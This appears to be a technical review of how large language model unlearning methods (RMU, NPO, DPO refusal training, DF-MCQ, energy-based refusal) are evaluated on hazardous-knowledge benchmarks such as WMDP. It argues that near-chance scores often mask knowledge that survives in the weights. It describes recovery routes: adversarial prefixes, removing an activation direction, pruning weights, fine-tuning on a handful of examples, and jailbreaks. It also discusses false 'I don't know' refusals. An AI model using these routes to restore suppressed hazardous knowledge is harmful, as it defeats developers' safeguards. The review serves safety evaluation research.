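Li and colleagues assumed that attackers would see the model's output and logits but not its activations, so their main test measured accuracy from the logits. They also considered providers that let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. They proposed that the provider apply unlearning after the customer's training and before making the model available, to remove any hazardous knowledge the customer had added. Liu and colleagues likewise assume that users can't access the weights. Łucki and colleagues gave themselves full access to the model, and they acknowledge that RMU's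 designers had not planned for this.

This defence supports a claim of reduced access. If a model answers hazardous questions no better than chance, people who ask them in that form get little help from it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this behavioural suppression and ranks it as the weakest level of forgetting, below a level at which the knowledge also fades from the model's internal representations. The survey places most methods that retrain the model on a forgetting objective at the weakest level. It says suppression can still hold against users without access to the weights, but only under standard conditions.

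That condition limits even the claim about access. Users can rephrase a question, reorder its options or ask for an explanation. The method that left Qwen3.5-4B's multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged shows how much a test can miss when it uses only one form of question. To claim reduced access, a developer therefore needs to test the kinds of requests that users will make, including hostile ones.

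Restricting users to an interface doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge, and it offers no protection if someone steals the weights or the developer later publishes them. Li and colleagues also wrote that unlearned models are inherently safer because, even after a successful jailbreak, they "lack the hazardous knowledge" that an attacker would need. This claim requires that the knowledge be gone or that the suppression withstand every jailbreak. Restricting attackers to the interface guarantees neither, because jailbreaks work through the interface.

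Some uses of unlearning only need to reduce access to knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that a provider could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virology researchers and security professionals. The provider would deliberately keep the hazardous knowledge in the original model, and the unlearned model would only have to stop everyone else from reaching it.

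### Whether failing to answer counts as unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No argue in *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely. They would reserve it for removing the influence of a specified set of training data, so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They object that papers often claim success when a model merely fails to produce the expected answer. Such tests favour methods that block answers, which encourages researchers to develop more of them. On this view, WMDP measures whether a method suppresses a capability, and a lower score is not evidence that the model matches a retrained one.

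They also challenge the premise that the questions sample what the model learned. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to make it forget them. If the model refuses to answer the problems from those solutions, it passes a test built from them. But it may have learned a general skill from the solutions and still use it on other problems. A fair test would include new problems and compare the model with one that was never trained on the solutions.

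The best practical reply is that exposure is often the main risk. If nobody can get a model to reveal a person's address or the steps for making a weapon, the developer may have achieved its whole aim. Yoon and colleagues discuss this reply under the heading "Isn't It Enough to Not Answer?" They agree that not answering can be enough when the goal is only to control outputs, but say it isn't enough when the task is to remove the data's influence or when the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model.

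Another objection is especially relevant to hazardous knowledge. A model retrained without the forget set may still know the facts in it, because other documents contain them too. Suppose that two biographies of the composer Ilse Varnholt mention the glass harmonica and a developer has to delete one of them. A model retrained on the other would still answer a question about the instrument correctly. Yoon and colleagues would count an unlearned model that did the same as a success, since the remaining biography is authorised data, but a developer trying to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses would count any retained knowledge of them as a failure. Yoon and colleagues reply that removing a fact whatever its source is a policy goal and should have a different name.

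Their definition therefore differs from removal, which means that the weights no longer hold the knowledge. But their criticism of the evidence doesn't depend on the definition. ECO lowers Zephyr-7B's accuracy to 24.7%, yet the weights still hold the hazardous knowledge and carry the influence of the documents it came from. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers added qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", and tied each to a stated guarantee and a suitable comparison. A chance score could then support a claim about behaviour on the kinds of questions tested, while a claim about data or weights would need separate evidence.

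## Refusal: a model trained to decline can score at chance

Companies that offer chat models routinely train them to refuse dangerous requests. This training teaches the model to write "I can't help with that" where it would otherwise have answered, but doesn't aim to remove knowledge. A refusal names no option, so it directly affects output scoring. Letter scoring ignores the written reply, so a refusal alone shouldn't affect it, but refusal training can still bring the letter score close to chance.

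### How preference training works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In refusal training, the prompt is a hazardous question, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected reply is the correct answer. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

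Here *x* is the prompt, *y*_w the preferred reply and *y*_l the rejected one. The model being trained gives a reply the probability *π*_θ, and the reference model gives it *π*_ref. The logistic function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the trained model moves from the reference model.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are zero and *σ* returns 0.5. Training reduces the loss by widening the gap between the two terms. It can make the refusal more probable, the correct answer less probable, or both. As the gap grows, *σ* approaches 1, the loss approaches zero and the updates become smaller.

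Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is an unlearning method derived from DPO. It has no preferred reply and only penalises the unwanted answer *y*. If *r* stands for the ratio *π*_θ(*y* | *x*) / *π*_ref(*y* | *x*), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

The only way to lower this loss is to make the answer less probable. Gradient ascent also makes the answer less probable, but NPO multiplies each gradient-ascent update by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). This factor starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the answer becomes improbable. It falls slowly when *β* is small. At 0.05, the value that Łucki and colleagues used, an answer that has become a thousand times less probable still gets updates at 83% of full strength. In their pilot runs, plain NPO wrecked the model's general abilities, so they added a retain loss to prevent this.

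Gu and colleagues found similar damage and attributed it to a loss that grows without limit as the answer's probability falls. Gradient ascent has such a loss, but the NPO loss shrinks to zero, so the weak restraint on training is a more likely cause.

### Why the correct letter loses its lead

Teaching a model to refuse raises the logit of the token that starts the refusal. The logits of A, B, C and D can stay as they were, in which case letter scoring still records the correct answer. Training against the rejected reply can change the order of these logits. In the training data that Łucki and colleagues built, this reply is the correct letter followed by the text of the option, such as "C. Glass harmonica", so making "C" less probable makes the whole reply less probable.

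The table applies this to the question about Ilse Varnholt's first instrument, again with invented logits. The last row has the same values for the letters and for "I" as the earlier example.

| Stage of training | "I" (starts a refusal) | A | B | C (correct) | D | Letter recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | C |
| Refusal made more probable | 8 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | C |
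| Correct answer also made less probable | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | B |

In the second and third rows, the model writes the same refusal, but the letter score changes from right to wrong. This can happen without the model losing the fact. If training lowers the probability of the correct letter on a question the model has never seen, the model may even have used its knowledge to identify that letter. Training could also weaken the link between answers and letters in general, which would leave the score near chance.

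A result from Gu and colleagues fits this explanation. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model (identified as Llama-3-8B in one place in the paper and Qwen3-8B in another) to refuse hazardous questions. The training rewarded refusals without penalising correct answers. Letter accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell only from 71.09% to 70.70%. However, the share of questions the model refused rose only from 6% to 15%, so this result tests a weak form of refusal training.

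### Refusal training compared with unlearning

Łucki and colleagues compared ordinary safety training, using DPO, with the unlearning methods RMU and NPO. All three started from Zephyr-7B. They used the RMU model published by its designers and trained the other two themselves. GPT-4o mini wrote about 10,000 four-option questions from each of WMDP's text collections. In the DPO data, the preferred reply to a hazardous question was one of 80 stock refusals. For questions from the retain set, the correct answer was preferred and the refusal was rejected. Half of the DPO training data concerned hazardous topics, a quarter came from the retain set and a quarter was ordinary conversation. NPO used the hazardous answers as its unwanted replies.

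The team chose letter scoring because it might detect knowledge that a refusal would hide. They consider unlearning to have failed, from a safety perspective, if someone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the targeted knowledge.

The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, except in the last row. The reading from an inner layer converts that layer's activations into logits for the four answer letters, and the table reports the result for the best layer.

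| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answer read from an inner layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial prefix added to the prompt | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Directions removed from the activations | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Small share of weights removed | – | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | – | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
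| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| MMLU, no intervention | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

With no intervention, the model trained to refuse with DPO scored closest to the 25% expected by chance, at 2.4 standard errors above it. The differences among the DPO, RMU and NPO models are small enough to be noise, but a developer who had only these scores would have to conclude that DPO removed at least as much knowledge as RMU or NPO.

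This result does not extend to cybersecurity, where the original model scored 42.6% and the versions trained on that subject scored 27.7% with RMU, 32.7% with NPO and 33.5% with DPO. Refusal training can satisfy the near-random criterion, but it doesn't always.

DPO also did the most general damage, lowering MMLU by more than eight points, compared with one point for RMU. The DPO model trained on biology scored 33.5% in cybersecurity, about the same as the one trained on cybersecurity (33.7%). Removing particular facts about viruses shouldn't have had that effect on cybersecurity questions.

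Some of the best evidence that DPO had only suppressed the knowledge came from a training problem. Developers usually wrap a user's message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates it from the model's reply. An early DPO model, trained only on prompts with the template, scored 28.7% on the biology questions with the template and 46.8% without it. Only the template differed between the tests, so the low score couldn't mean that the knowledge was gone. Łucki and colleagues then applied the template to a random half of the training examples, which gave the final model a low score in both formats.

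### What ten harmless examples brought back

Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples raised the DPO model's biology accuracy from 27.9% to 57.0%, or about 370 more correct answers. The gain was about 400 for RMU and 300 for NPO. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. Ten examples about ordinary biology can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions on hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully.

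The examples for DPO and NPO were multiple-choice questions with their answers, so they trained the model to answer again in the format of the test. The examples for RMU came from the retain corpus. This helps explain why so little training undid the refusals, but it doesn't provide another source for the facts.

The adversarial prefixes, which changed only the prompt, raised accuracy by at least 16 points for every method. Removing between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights raised it by at least 10 points, also without training the model on any biology.

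NPO was harder to reverse than DPO in every test in the table, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it. But NPO also lowered MMLU by six points, so general damage may account for part of the difference. The full recovery after 1,000 examples suggests that the knowledge was still present, though harder to recover.

The inner-layer reading was least accurate for RMU, staying close to chance throughout the model. For DPO, its accuracy reached 48.2% according to the table of results, or 56% according to the text. RMU still lost all its effect when the researchers removed the directions it had added to the activations. An evaluator who relied on the inner-layer reading would have missed this and judged RMU far more thorough than refusal training.

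Łucki and colleagues concluded that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. Their results show that all three methods left most of the biology knowledge in place, and that the ordinary score did not reflect this. But their conclusion is slightly overstated, because the methods hid the knowledge in different places and did very different amounts of damage.

### Refusals that change when someone asks again

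Gu and colleagues argue that an honest unlearned model should admit that it doesn't know the answer and should not change its position when asked again. On open-ended versions of the biology questions, an RMU model refused only 1.36% of the time.

Training the RMU model on refusals raised the share of questions it refused to 63.41%. The researchers then asked, after each refusal, whether the model was really sure that it didn't know. Only 26.17% of all questions got a refusal in the first round and a consistent reply in the second. Their method, ReVa, pushes activations on forget-set text towards a pattern recorded from refusals of unanswerable questions. When they applied it after RMU, 60.86% of questions got a refusal in the first round, and 45.42% got both a refusal and a consistent reply in the second. In a longer test with paraphrased follow-up questions, the refusal rate fell from 63.98%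 in the first round to 25.49% in the fifth.

ReVa had almost no effect without RMU. Biology accuracy stayed at 64.73%, and the model refused 2.43% of questions. The paper takes this as a sign that a model needs to forget before it can refuse honestly. Based on the drop in accuracy, it describes RMU as having "successfully erased the target knowledge". But in the ten-example experiment, an RMU version of Zephyr-7B regained nearly all of its lost accuracy, which contradicts that claim. A ReVa model's answer that it doesn't know may therefore be false, even if the model gives that answer consistently.

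Abandoning a refusal doesn't show whether a model has the knowledge either, because the model might give in and then guess. Gu and colleagues accept that stable refusal is necessary for honest unlearning but not sufficient.

A different kind of false refusal appeared in multiple-choice tests with a fifth option, E, which read "I don't know". The NPO version of an eight-billion-parameter model chose E on 71.01% of questions. It chose E on 71.12% when the text was changed to "I like the weather in California", so it was responding to the letter or its position. When the "I don't know" option was moved to random positions, the NPO version of Zephyr-7B chose it 19.24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. An evaluator who counted these choices as admissions of ignorance would have misread both models.

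### When the test result is the training target

A method called DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions) deliberately flattens the letter scores, which DPO does only as a side effect. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* proposes it for removing knowledge of particular people, and presents it as true unlearning, in contrast to methods that only obscure the knowledge.

The paper treats a fact as a link between a subject and an object, such as the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach and his birthplace, Rantzau. Unlearning breaks the link, which should leave the model as uncertain about the birthplace as a model trained without the fact. Obfuscation adds false links to other places but leaves the true one in place. The model is then less uncertain than it would be after unlearning, and a question that rules out the false answers may still elicit the true one. The paper also counts refusal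 as a sign of unlearning, on the grounds that a well-trained chat model should decline when it lacks a fact.

To apply DF-MCQ, a language model first writes 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about the person. Nobody needs to mark the correct options, because training pushes the model towards giving every option the same probability. A retain loss keeps its answers about 100 celebrities as they were. The unlearning loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For *C* options, with *P* the model's probabilities and *U* the flat distribution, it simplifies to

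$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U) = \ln C - H(P)$$

where *H*(*P*) is the entropy. Since ln *C* is constant, training that minimises this loss maximises entropy.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on questions about ten people from Wikipedia. For comparison, they used WHP+, an obfuscation method that trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in. Each multiple-choice question had five options, so guessing would score 20% and the highest possible entropy was 1.61.

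| Measure | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of open-ended questions | 0% | 9.23% | 92.72% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 74.26% | 36.73% | 18.86% |
| Multiple-choice entropy | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Accuracy on related facts to be kept | 76.73% | 73.08% | 63.19% |

WHP+ clearly leaves some knowledge accessible, since its accuracy is well above 20%. DF-MCQ's accuracy and entropy match those of a guesser, but they are also what it was trained to produce. The test used new questions, so the result shows that the flattening generalizes beyond the training set. It can't show why the probabilities are flat, because any change that flattens them lowers the loss, whether or not the model still has the knowledge.

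The flatness is a little suspicious by the paper's own definition. A model that had never learned about Wattenbach could still infer from his name that he was probably German, and would assign some birthplaces higher probability than others. The paper notes that names may suggest nationalities. Yet average entropy after DF-MCQ was 1.61 for each of the five pairs of people tested, which is the maximum to two decimal places. An ignorant model's entropy would usually be lower.

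The refusals are better evidence, because the loss contains no refusal text. The model learned to spread its probability more evenly across the answer letters, and then began to write that it had no information about the person. But after each round of training, the researchers asked it for a passage about the person and adjusted the learning rate to make it refuse, so they also selected for refusal.

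As a further check, they asked yes-or-no questions and instructed the model to answer one or the other. After DF-MCQ, the model said yes to 77.60% of the true statements about the targets and to between 58% and 75% of the false ones, depending on the set. With only 23 true statements, a gap of that size could be luck. The average entropy on the true statements was 0.65 out of a possible 0.69. Since the questions had no lettered options, these results make it less likely that DF-MCQ merely disrupted the choice of letters.

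The paper argues that removing the knowledge is the easiest way for a model to produce flat probabilities. The model could instead have learned to respond with uncertainty or a refusal whenever the target's name appears. That rule would satisfy both the unlearning loss and the retain loss, and it would also produce the refusals and the uncertain yes-or-no answers. The paper finds that the flattening is tied mainly to the target individual, which fits both explanations. Fine-tuning the model on facts about other people could help distinguish them, but the paper reports no such test. It also describes the boundary between obfuscation and unlearning as unclear.

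Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, start from the position that refusal leaves the knowledge intact and open to recovery. They try to combine deletion with refusal. Their method calculates a quantity called free energy from the logits *z* over the whole vocabulary:

$$E = -T \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}$$

*T* is a constant called the temperature. The paper treats low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer and high energy as a sign that it lacks one. Training raises the energy on forget-set material and keeps it low on retained material. In use, if a reply's energy exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the reply with a refusal.

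On Zephyr-7B, the method lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 64.62% to 25.67%, and MMLU accuracy from 58.53% to 52.63%. The WMDP result meets the near-random criterion almost exactly. Energy adds little independent support for deletion, because training was meant to change it. Energy can also change without any loss of knowledge. Subtracting 5 from every logit raises the energy by 5 but leaves every probability unchanged, so the model would give the same answers. The fall in letter accuracy shows that training did more than shift every logit equally, but not whether it deleted the knowledge or suppressed it.

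Yang and colleagues also report that their method held up well on TOFU against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model on the forgotten material. They credit the stability of the energy scores, which keeps the refusals in place. Refusals that survive attacks are useful to a developer, but the system could keep refusing whether or not the model still held the facts.

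## Gibberish: disturbing the model's internal state on hazardous text

When someone asks an RMU model about hazardous biology, it often writes gibberish instead of an answer or a refusal. In a 2024 test, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B replied to a question about drug-resistant influenza with the word "The" and a long run of line breaks. RMU trains the model to enter an abnormal internal state on forget-set text, not to give any particular reply, and that state causes both the gibberish and the low letter score.

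### The two losses in RMU

A language model processes a prompt in layers. For each token it keeps a vector of activations, and each layer adds its own output to this running total. Li and colleagues apply both parts of the RMU loss to the running total at one chosen layer. The forget loss for a passage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t} \left\| M_{\mathrm{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|_2^2$$

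Here *L*_f is the number of tokens in the passage, and *M*_updated(*t*) is the vector that the model being trained produces for token *t*. The vector **u** has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and the number *c* sets the length of the target vector, *c***u**. The double bars with the small 2s stand for squared distance, so the loss reaches zero only if the model produces *c***u** for every token in the passage.

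Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the target is (6, 3), and two different questions produce the vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1). Their squared distances from the target are 26 and 32. If training moves them to (5, 3) and (6, 2), both squared distances fall to 1. The vectors also move closer to each other, from 3.2 units apart to 1.4, which makes the two questions harder for later layers to distinguish.

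The retain loss limits the damage to everything else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t} \left\| M_{\mathrm{updated}}(t) - M_{\mathrm{frozen}}(t) \right\|_2^2$$

*M*_frozen(*t*) is the vector that an unaltered copy of the model produces for the same token of retain-set text, and *L*_r is the number of tokens. Training minimises the forget loss plus *α* times the retain loss. For Zephyr-7B, *α* is 1,200, so a squared deviation of 0.01 on Wikitext adds as much to the total loss as a squared distance of 12 on a hazardous paper.

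Li and colleagues changed only three consecutive layers, which end at layer 7 in the 32-layer Zephyr-7B. Within those layers, they changed only the MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, because they think models encode knowledge there. If so, the MLPs in the other 29 layers still hold whatever knowledge they held before. They acknowledged the problem, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

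### Which scores belong to CUT and which to RMU

CUT, the method in the first release of the WMDP paper, used a direction meant to steer the model towards ignorance. The method computed this direction by subtracting the model's activations when prompted to act as an expert in the subject from its activations when prompted to act as a novice.

In further tests, Li and colleagues showed that CUT's effect came from making the activations larger, not from steering them in a particular direction. They replaced the novice vector with a random one of the same length, reported the same performance and renamed the method RMU. This result weakens the idea that the model has become a novice, since a random vector carries no information about what a novice would know.

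*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) supports this with an experiment on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B that gave RMU a different target vector, one associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned, and they also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The choice of direction therefore affects what else changes in the model, but many directions will lower the WMDP score.

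*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes two variants of RMU with different targets. Adaptive RMU scales the target's length to the size of the original activations. Random Steering Vector's target is the original activation plus a random vector, so it still contains information about the question, unlike RMU's fixed target.

CUT's scores for Zephyr-7B, 29.3% in biology and 24.9% in cybersecurity, come from the first release, while the RMU scores in the table are from the later edition, which has fewer questions. Virology here refers to the MMLU subject, which covers textbook material.

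| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU virology | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | Original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 58.6% | 57.2% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 55.4% | 22.3% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Original | 74.8% | 52.0% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 68.2% |
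| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 34.0% | 30.8% | 54.7% | 34.3% | 67.1% |

Li and colleagues describe the results for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B as near random. The biology scores for these two models and Mixtral-8x7B are all more than four standard errors above 25%, and Mixtral-8x7B's is more than seven above.

The later edition also reuses some results from the first release, including the experiment in which fine-tuning restored an unlearned model's cybersecurity score. The text now matches the figure caption in identifying the fine-tuning data as the forget corpus, so the experiment can't show that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

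### One question's path through the edited model

When the RMU version of Zephyr-7B is given a four-option question about influenza, its first few layers respond to the subject, an inference based mainly on which scores fell. Accuracy on textbook virology dropped to about chance, while accuracy on WMDP chemistry didn't change. The edited layers apparently respond to anything that resembles the virology papers in the forget set, whether or not it is dangerous. Training on Wikitext, the retain set, did little to preserve textbook virology.

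The edited layers then add a large vector to the running total. In Yi-34B, Li and colleagues saw activations on hazardous text grow sharply after about 200 training updates, while those on ordinary biology and computing text stayed close to the original model's. In the 2024 study of Zephyr-7B, activations on hazardous prompts suddenly diverged from the original model's and became much longer just after the layer where RMU applies its loss. The researchers called the added vector "junk".

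Later layers receive little usable information about the question. This is again an inference, but the model's design makes it plausible. Each layer rescales the running total to a standard size before using it. If the part that depends on the question has length 1 and the junk vector, at right angles to it, has length 10, rescaling leaves the question's part at about a tenth of its usual strength.

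In an invented example, the junk vector alone produces logits of 3.0 for A, 3.4 for B, 3.1 for C and 2.9 for D. The question used to add 2.5 to the correct letter's logit, but now adds only a tenth of that, 0.25. If C is correct, its logit rises to 3.35, still below B's 3.4. A and D start lower than C, so they also stay below B when they are correct. The model therefore picks B every time and scores 25% on a balanced answer key.

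Real models are more complicated than this, because their later layers do more than add up their inputs. Liao and colleagues found signs that models damaged by gradient ascent choose the same letter regardless of the question. RMU's scores of 31% to 34% in biology suggest that its letters still depend slightly on the question. Even so, this account doesn't require the model to have lost any facts.

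### What came back when researchers removed one direction

If RMU mostly works by adding a vector, removing that vector should undo much of RMU's effect. The 2024 study tested this by preventing the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from adding anything in the junk direction. The model's activations returned most of the way to normal, and it wrote coherent sentences about hazardous subjects again.

It also answered many more questions correctly. In *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (2026), duahaulaplanh reports that removing the direction closed about 71% of the accuracy gap between the RMU model and the original in biology, and about 45% in cybersecurity. The intervention supplied no facts about either subject, so the facts behind the recovered answers must already have been in the model.

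The repair closed only part of the gap. On the influenza question, the original model's answer named a mutation that makes the virus resistant to a particular drug. The repaired model's answer was fluent but stated that no such mutation was known. The researchers called the part they could reverse shallow and the rest deep. They suspected that some MLP neurons that had once helped to answer these questions now produced junk, and that removing the junk didn't restore what the neurons used to contribute. Their attempts to check this were inconclusive.

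"Deep" may overstate the result, because it covers whatever one intervention failed to restore, which could include knowledge the intervention didn't reach. Łucki and colleagues later used a similar method to restore an RMU version of Zephyr-7B to the original model's biology accuracy, so the missing 29% in biology was probably still in the model too. No comparable result settles the question for cybersecurity, where more of the loss remained.

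A replication on another model gave a similar split. It is an informal one, a blog post based on an undergraduate thesis, and covers only Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. duahaulaplanh measured recovery as

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ablated}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{RMU}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{original}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{RMU}}}$$

where Acc is accuracy and "ablated" refers to the RMU model with the junk direction removed. Recovery was 74.2% in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity. As a control, duahaulaplanh removed a random direction at right angles to the junk direction, and almost nothing came back. Disturbing the activations in an arbitrary way is therefore not enough to restore the answers.

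A single direction, the average of the biology and cybersecurity directions, worked for both subjects. The two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), which the post takes as evidence of a shared mechanism. But much of the similarity may come from how RMU draws its random vectors. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, so even two vectors drawn independently have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 before any training.

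The replication also offers some evidence for the first step in the influenza example, where the model responds to the question's subject. duahaulaplanh used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features, to find which features contributed to the junk direction. In the original model, these features concerned general topics such as programming and statistics. In the RMU model, they included infectious diseases and medical imaging. The edited model seems to use knowledge of the subject to detect questions that should trigger the disruption. Recognising a subject takes much less knowledge than answering questions about it, so this doesn't show that any particular fact survived.

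Some medical features were still active after the junk direction was removed. Also removing one of these features raised biology accuracy from 50.59% to 51.68%, and duahaulaplanh treats such features as a first glimpse of the deep part. But cybersecurity accuracy rose slightly more, from 32.16% to 33.71%, and MMLU accuracy rose too, so the feature may have been interfering with the model in general.

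### Why probes and an adversarial search found nothing

Li and colleagues had looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes, which did only slightly better than chance at every layer. The junk vector alone doesn't explain this, because if RMU added exactly the same vector to every activation, a probe could learn to subtract it and work as well as before.

Probes more likely fail because the edited model never computes the answer. In the early layers, even the original model has probably not computed it yet. The later layers that would compute it are unchanged in the RMU model, but the junk direction swamps their input. Their weights can therefore hold the knowledge while their activations show no sign of it. When researchers remove the junk direction, those layers receive nearly normal input and produce correct answers again.

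The adversarial test on Yi-34B had a similar limitation. GCG searches for text that makes a model begin its reply with a chosen phrase. The phrase has to be several tokens long, so Li and colleagues removed the answer options and let the model write freely. At the end of the search, the RMU model's biology reply opened with a few words of the phrase and then repeated "more" and "A". Its cybersecurity reply was mostly single letters and commas. The original model gave fluent answers to both prompts early in the search, and the team took the difference as a sign that "unlearning persists even under optimization pressure".

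This interpretation was reasonable in early 2024, when researchers mainly used such attacks against refusals. A model trained to refuse usually answers once an attack has forced it past the first few words. If a model still produced nonsense after seven hours of searching, researchers had reason to suspect that it had lost the knowledge.

But forcing the opening words doesn't remove the disturbance from the activations. The search also relies on estimates of how small changes to the prompt would affect the reply, and these offer little guidance if the reply barely depends on the prompt. A failed search could therefore mean the disturbance had blocked the search as well as the answer. Łucki and colleagues later recovered much of the biology score with a stronger attack.

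Ignorance also doesn't normally produce gibberish. A person who has never studied virology can still write a grammatical sentence about it, and so can a language model that never read the relevant papers. The model might guess, make something up or say that it doesn't know. If a model writes well about every subject except one, and produces gibberish about that one, something in the model is reacting to the subject.

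The breakdown takes different forms. When duahaulaplanh asked the RMU version of Gemma-2-2B why some strains of tuberculosis are more virulent than others, the model produced a numbered list that alternately called them more and less virulent. Each line was grammatical, so a simple check for broken text might have passed the answer.

### Methods that damage the whole model

RMU confines most of its damage to the forget set and closely related subjects. Unlearning can also lower the forget-set score by damaging the whole model, since a model that can't process any question will answer them all at random. Li and colleagues compared RMU with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU trains the model away from its usual output on forget-set text and towards random replies. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. SSD weakens the weights that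 matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.33 | 58.1% | 63.7% | 44.0% |
| RMU | 7.10 | 57.1% | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| SSD | 5.48 | 40.7% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| SCRUB | 1.43 | 51.2% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| LLMU | 1.00 | 44.7% | 59.5% | 39.5% |

MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate a model's conversation from 1 to 10, so LLMU's 1.00 is the lowest possible score. LLMU also lowered the model's MMLU score by 13.4 points but its WMDP biology score by only 4.2, so it did more harm to general knowledge than to the knowledge it was meant to remove.

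LLMU's result also shows that letter scoring depends little on a model's ability to write. The model had the worst possible conversation score, and its written replies would have suggested total ignorance, but it still ranked the correct letter first on nearly 60% of the biology questions.

The comparison may be unfair to the older methods. SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues had to adapt all three methods to this task. For example, they cut LLMU's training passages to 200 characters each. They also note that SCRUB tends to do badly when the forget set doesn't include most of the relevant training data, as was the case here. The scores are for these adapted versions on Zephyr-7B, and another team might have got better results from the same methods.

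General damage is fairly easy to detect because it lowers MMLU or MT-Bench scores along with the forget-set score. RMU lowers MMLU by only 1.0 point and MT-Bench by only 0.23, so evaluators have to read what the model writes about the forget set to find the gibberish.

### Counting suppression and broken output separately

In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) propose a way to do this. Their protocol, LENS (Level-based Evaluation of Narrative Suppression), tests whether unlearning can stop a model from presenting a disputed political narrative as credible. One of their two examples is the claim that NATO expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine. They tested four models of about 12 billion parameters and didn't include RMU or WMDP, but their scoring could apply to any written answers.

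They count how many of *N* replies repeat the narrative before unlearning (*B*), how many usable replies still repeat it afterwards (*A*), and how many replies afterwards are degraded (*D*), meaning empty, repetitive or otherwise broken. From these they calculate the Suppression-Collapse Efficiency, or SCE:

$$s = \frac{\max(B-A,\,0)}{\max(B,\,1)}, \qquad g = \frac{D}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SCE} = s\,(1-g)^2$$

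Suppression, *s*, is the share of the original repetitions that disappeared, and degradation, *g*, is the share of replies that are broken. In the worked example, 40 of 50 replies repeat the narrative before unlearning. Afterwards, 10 usable replies still repeat it and 5 others are broken. Suppression is 30/40, or 0.75, degradation is 5/50, or 0.10, and the SCE is 0.75 × 0.9², or about 0.608.

The square makes the penalty grow quickly. If half the replies are broken, the SCE can't exceed 0.25, and if all of them are, it is zero even though the narrative has disappeared. By comparison, a model that writes only gibberish about hazardous biology can fully meet the near-random criterion.

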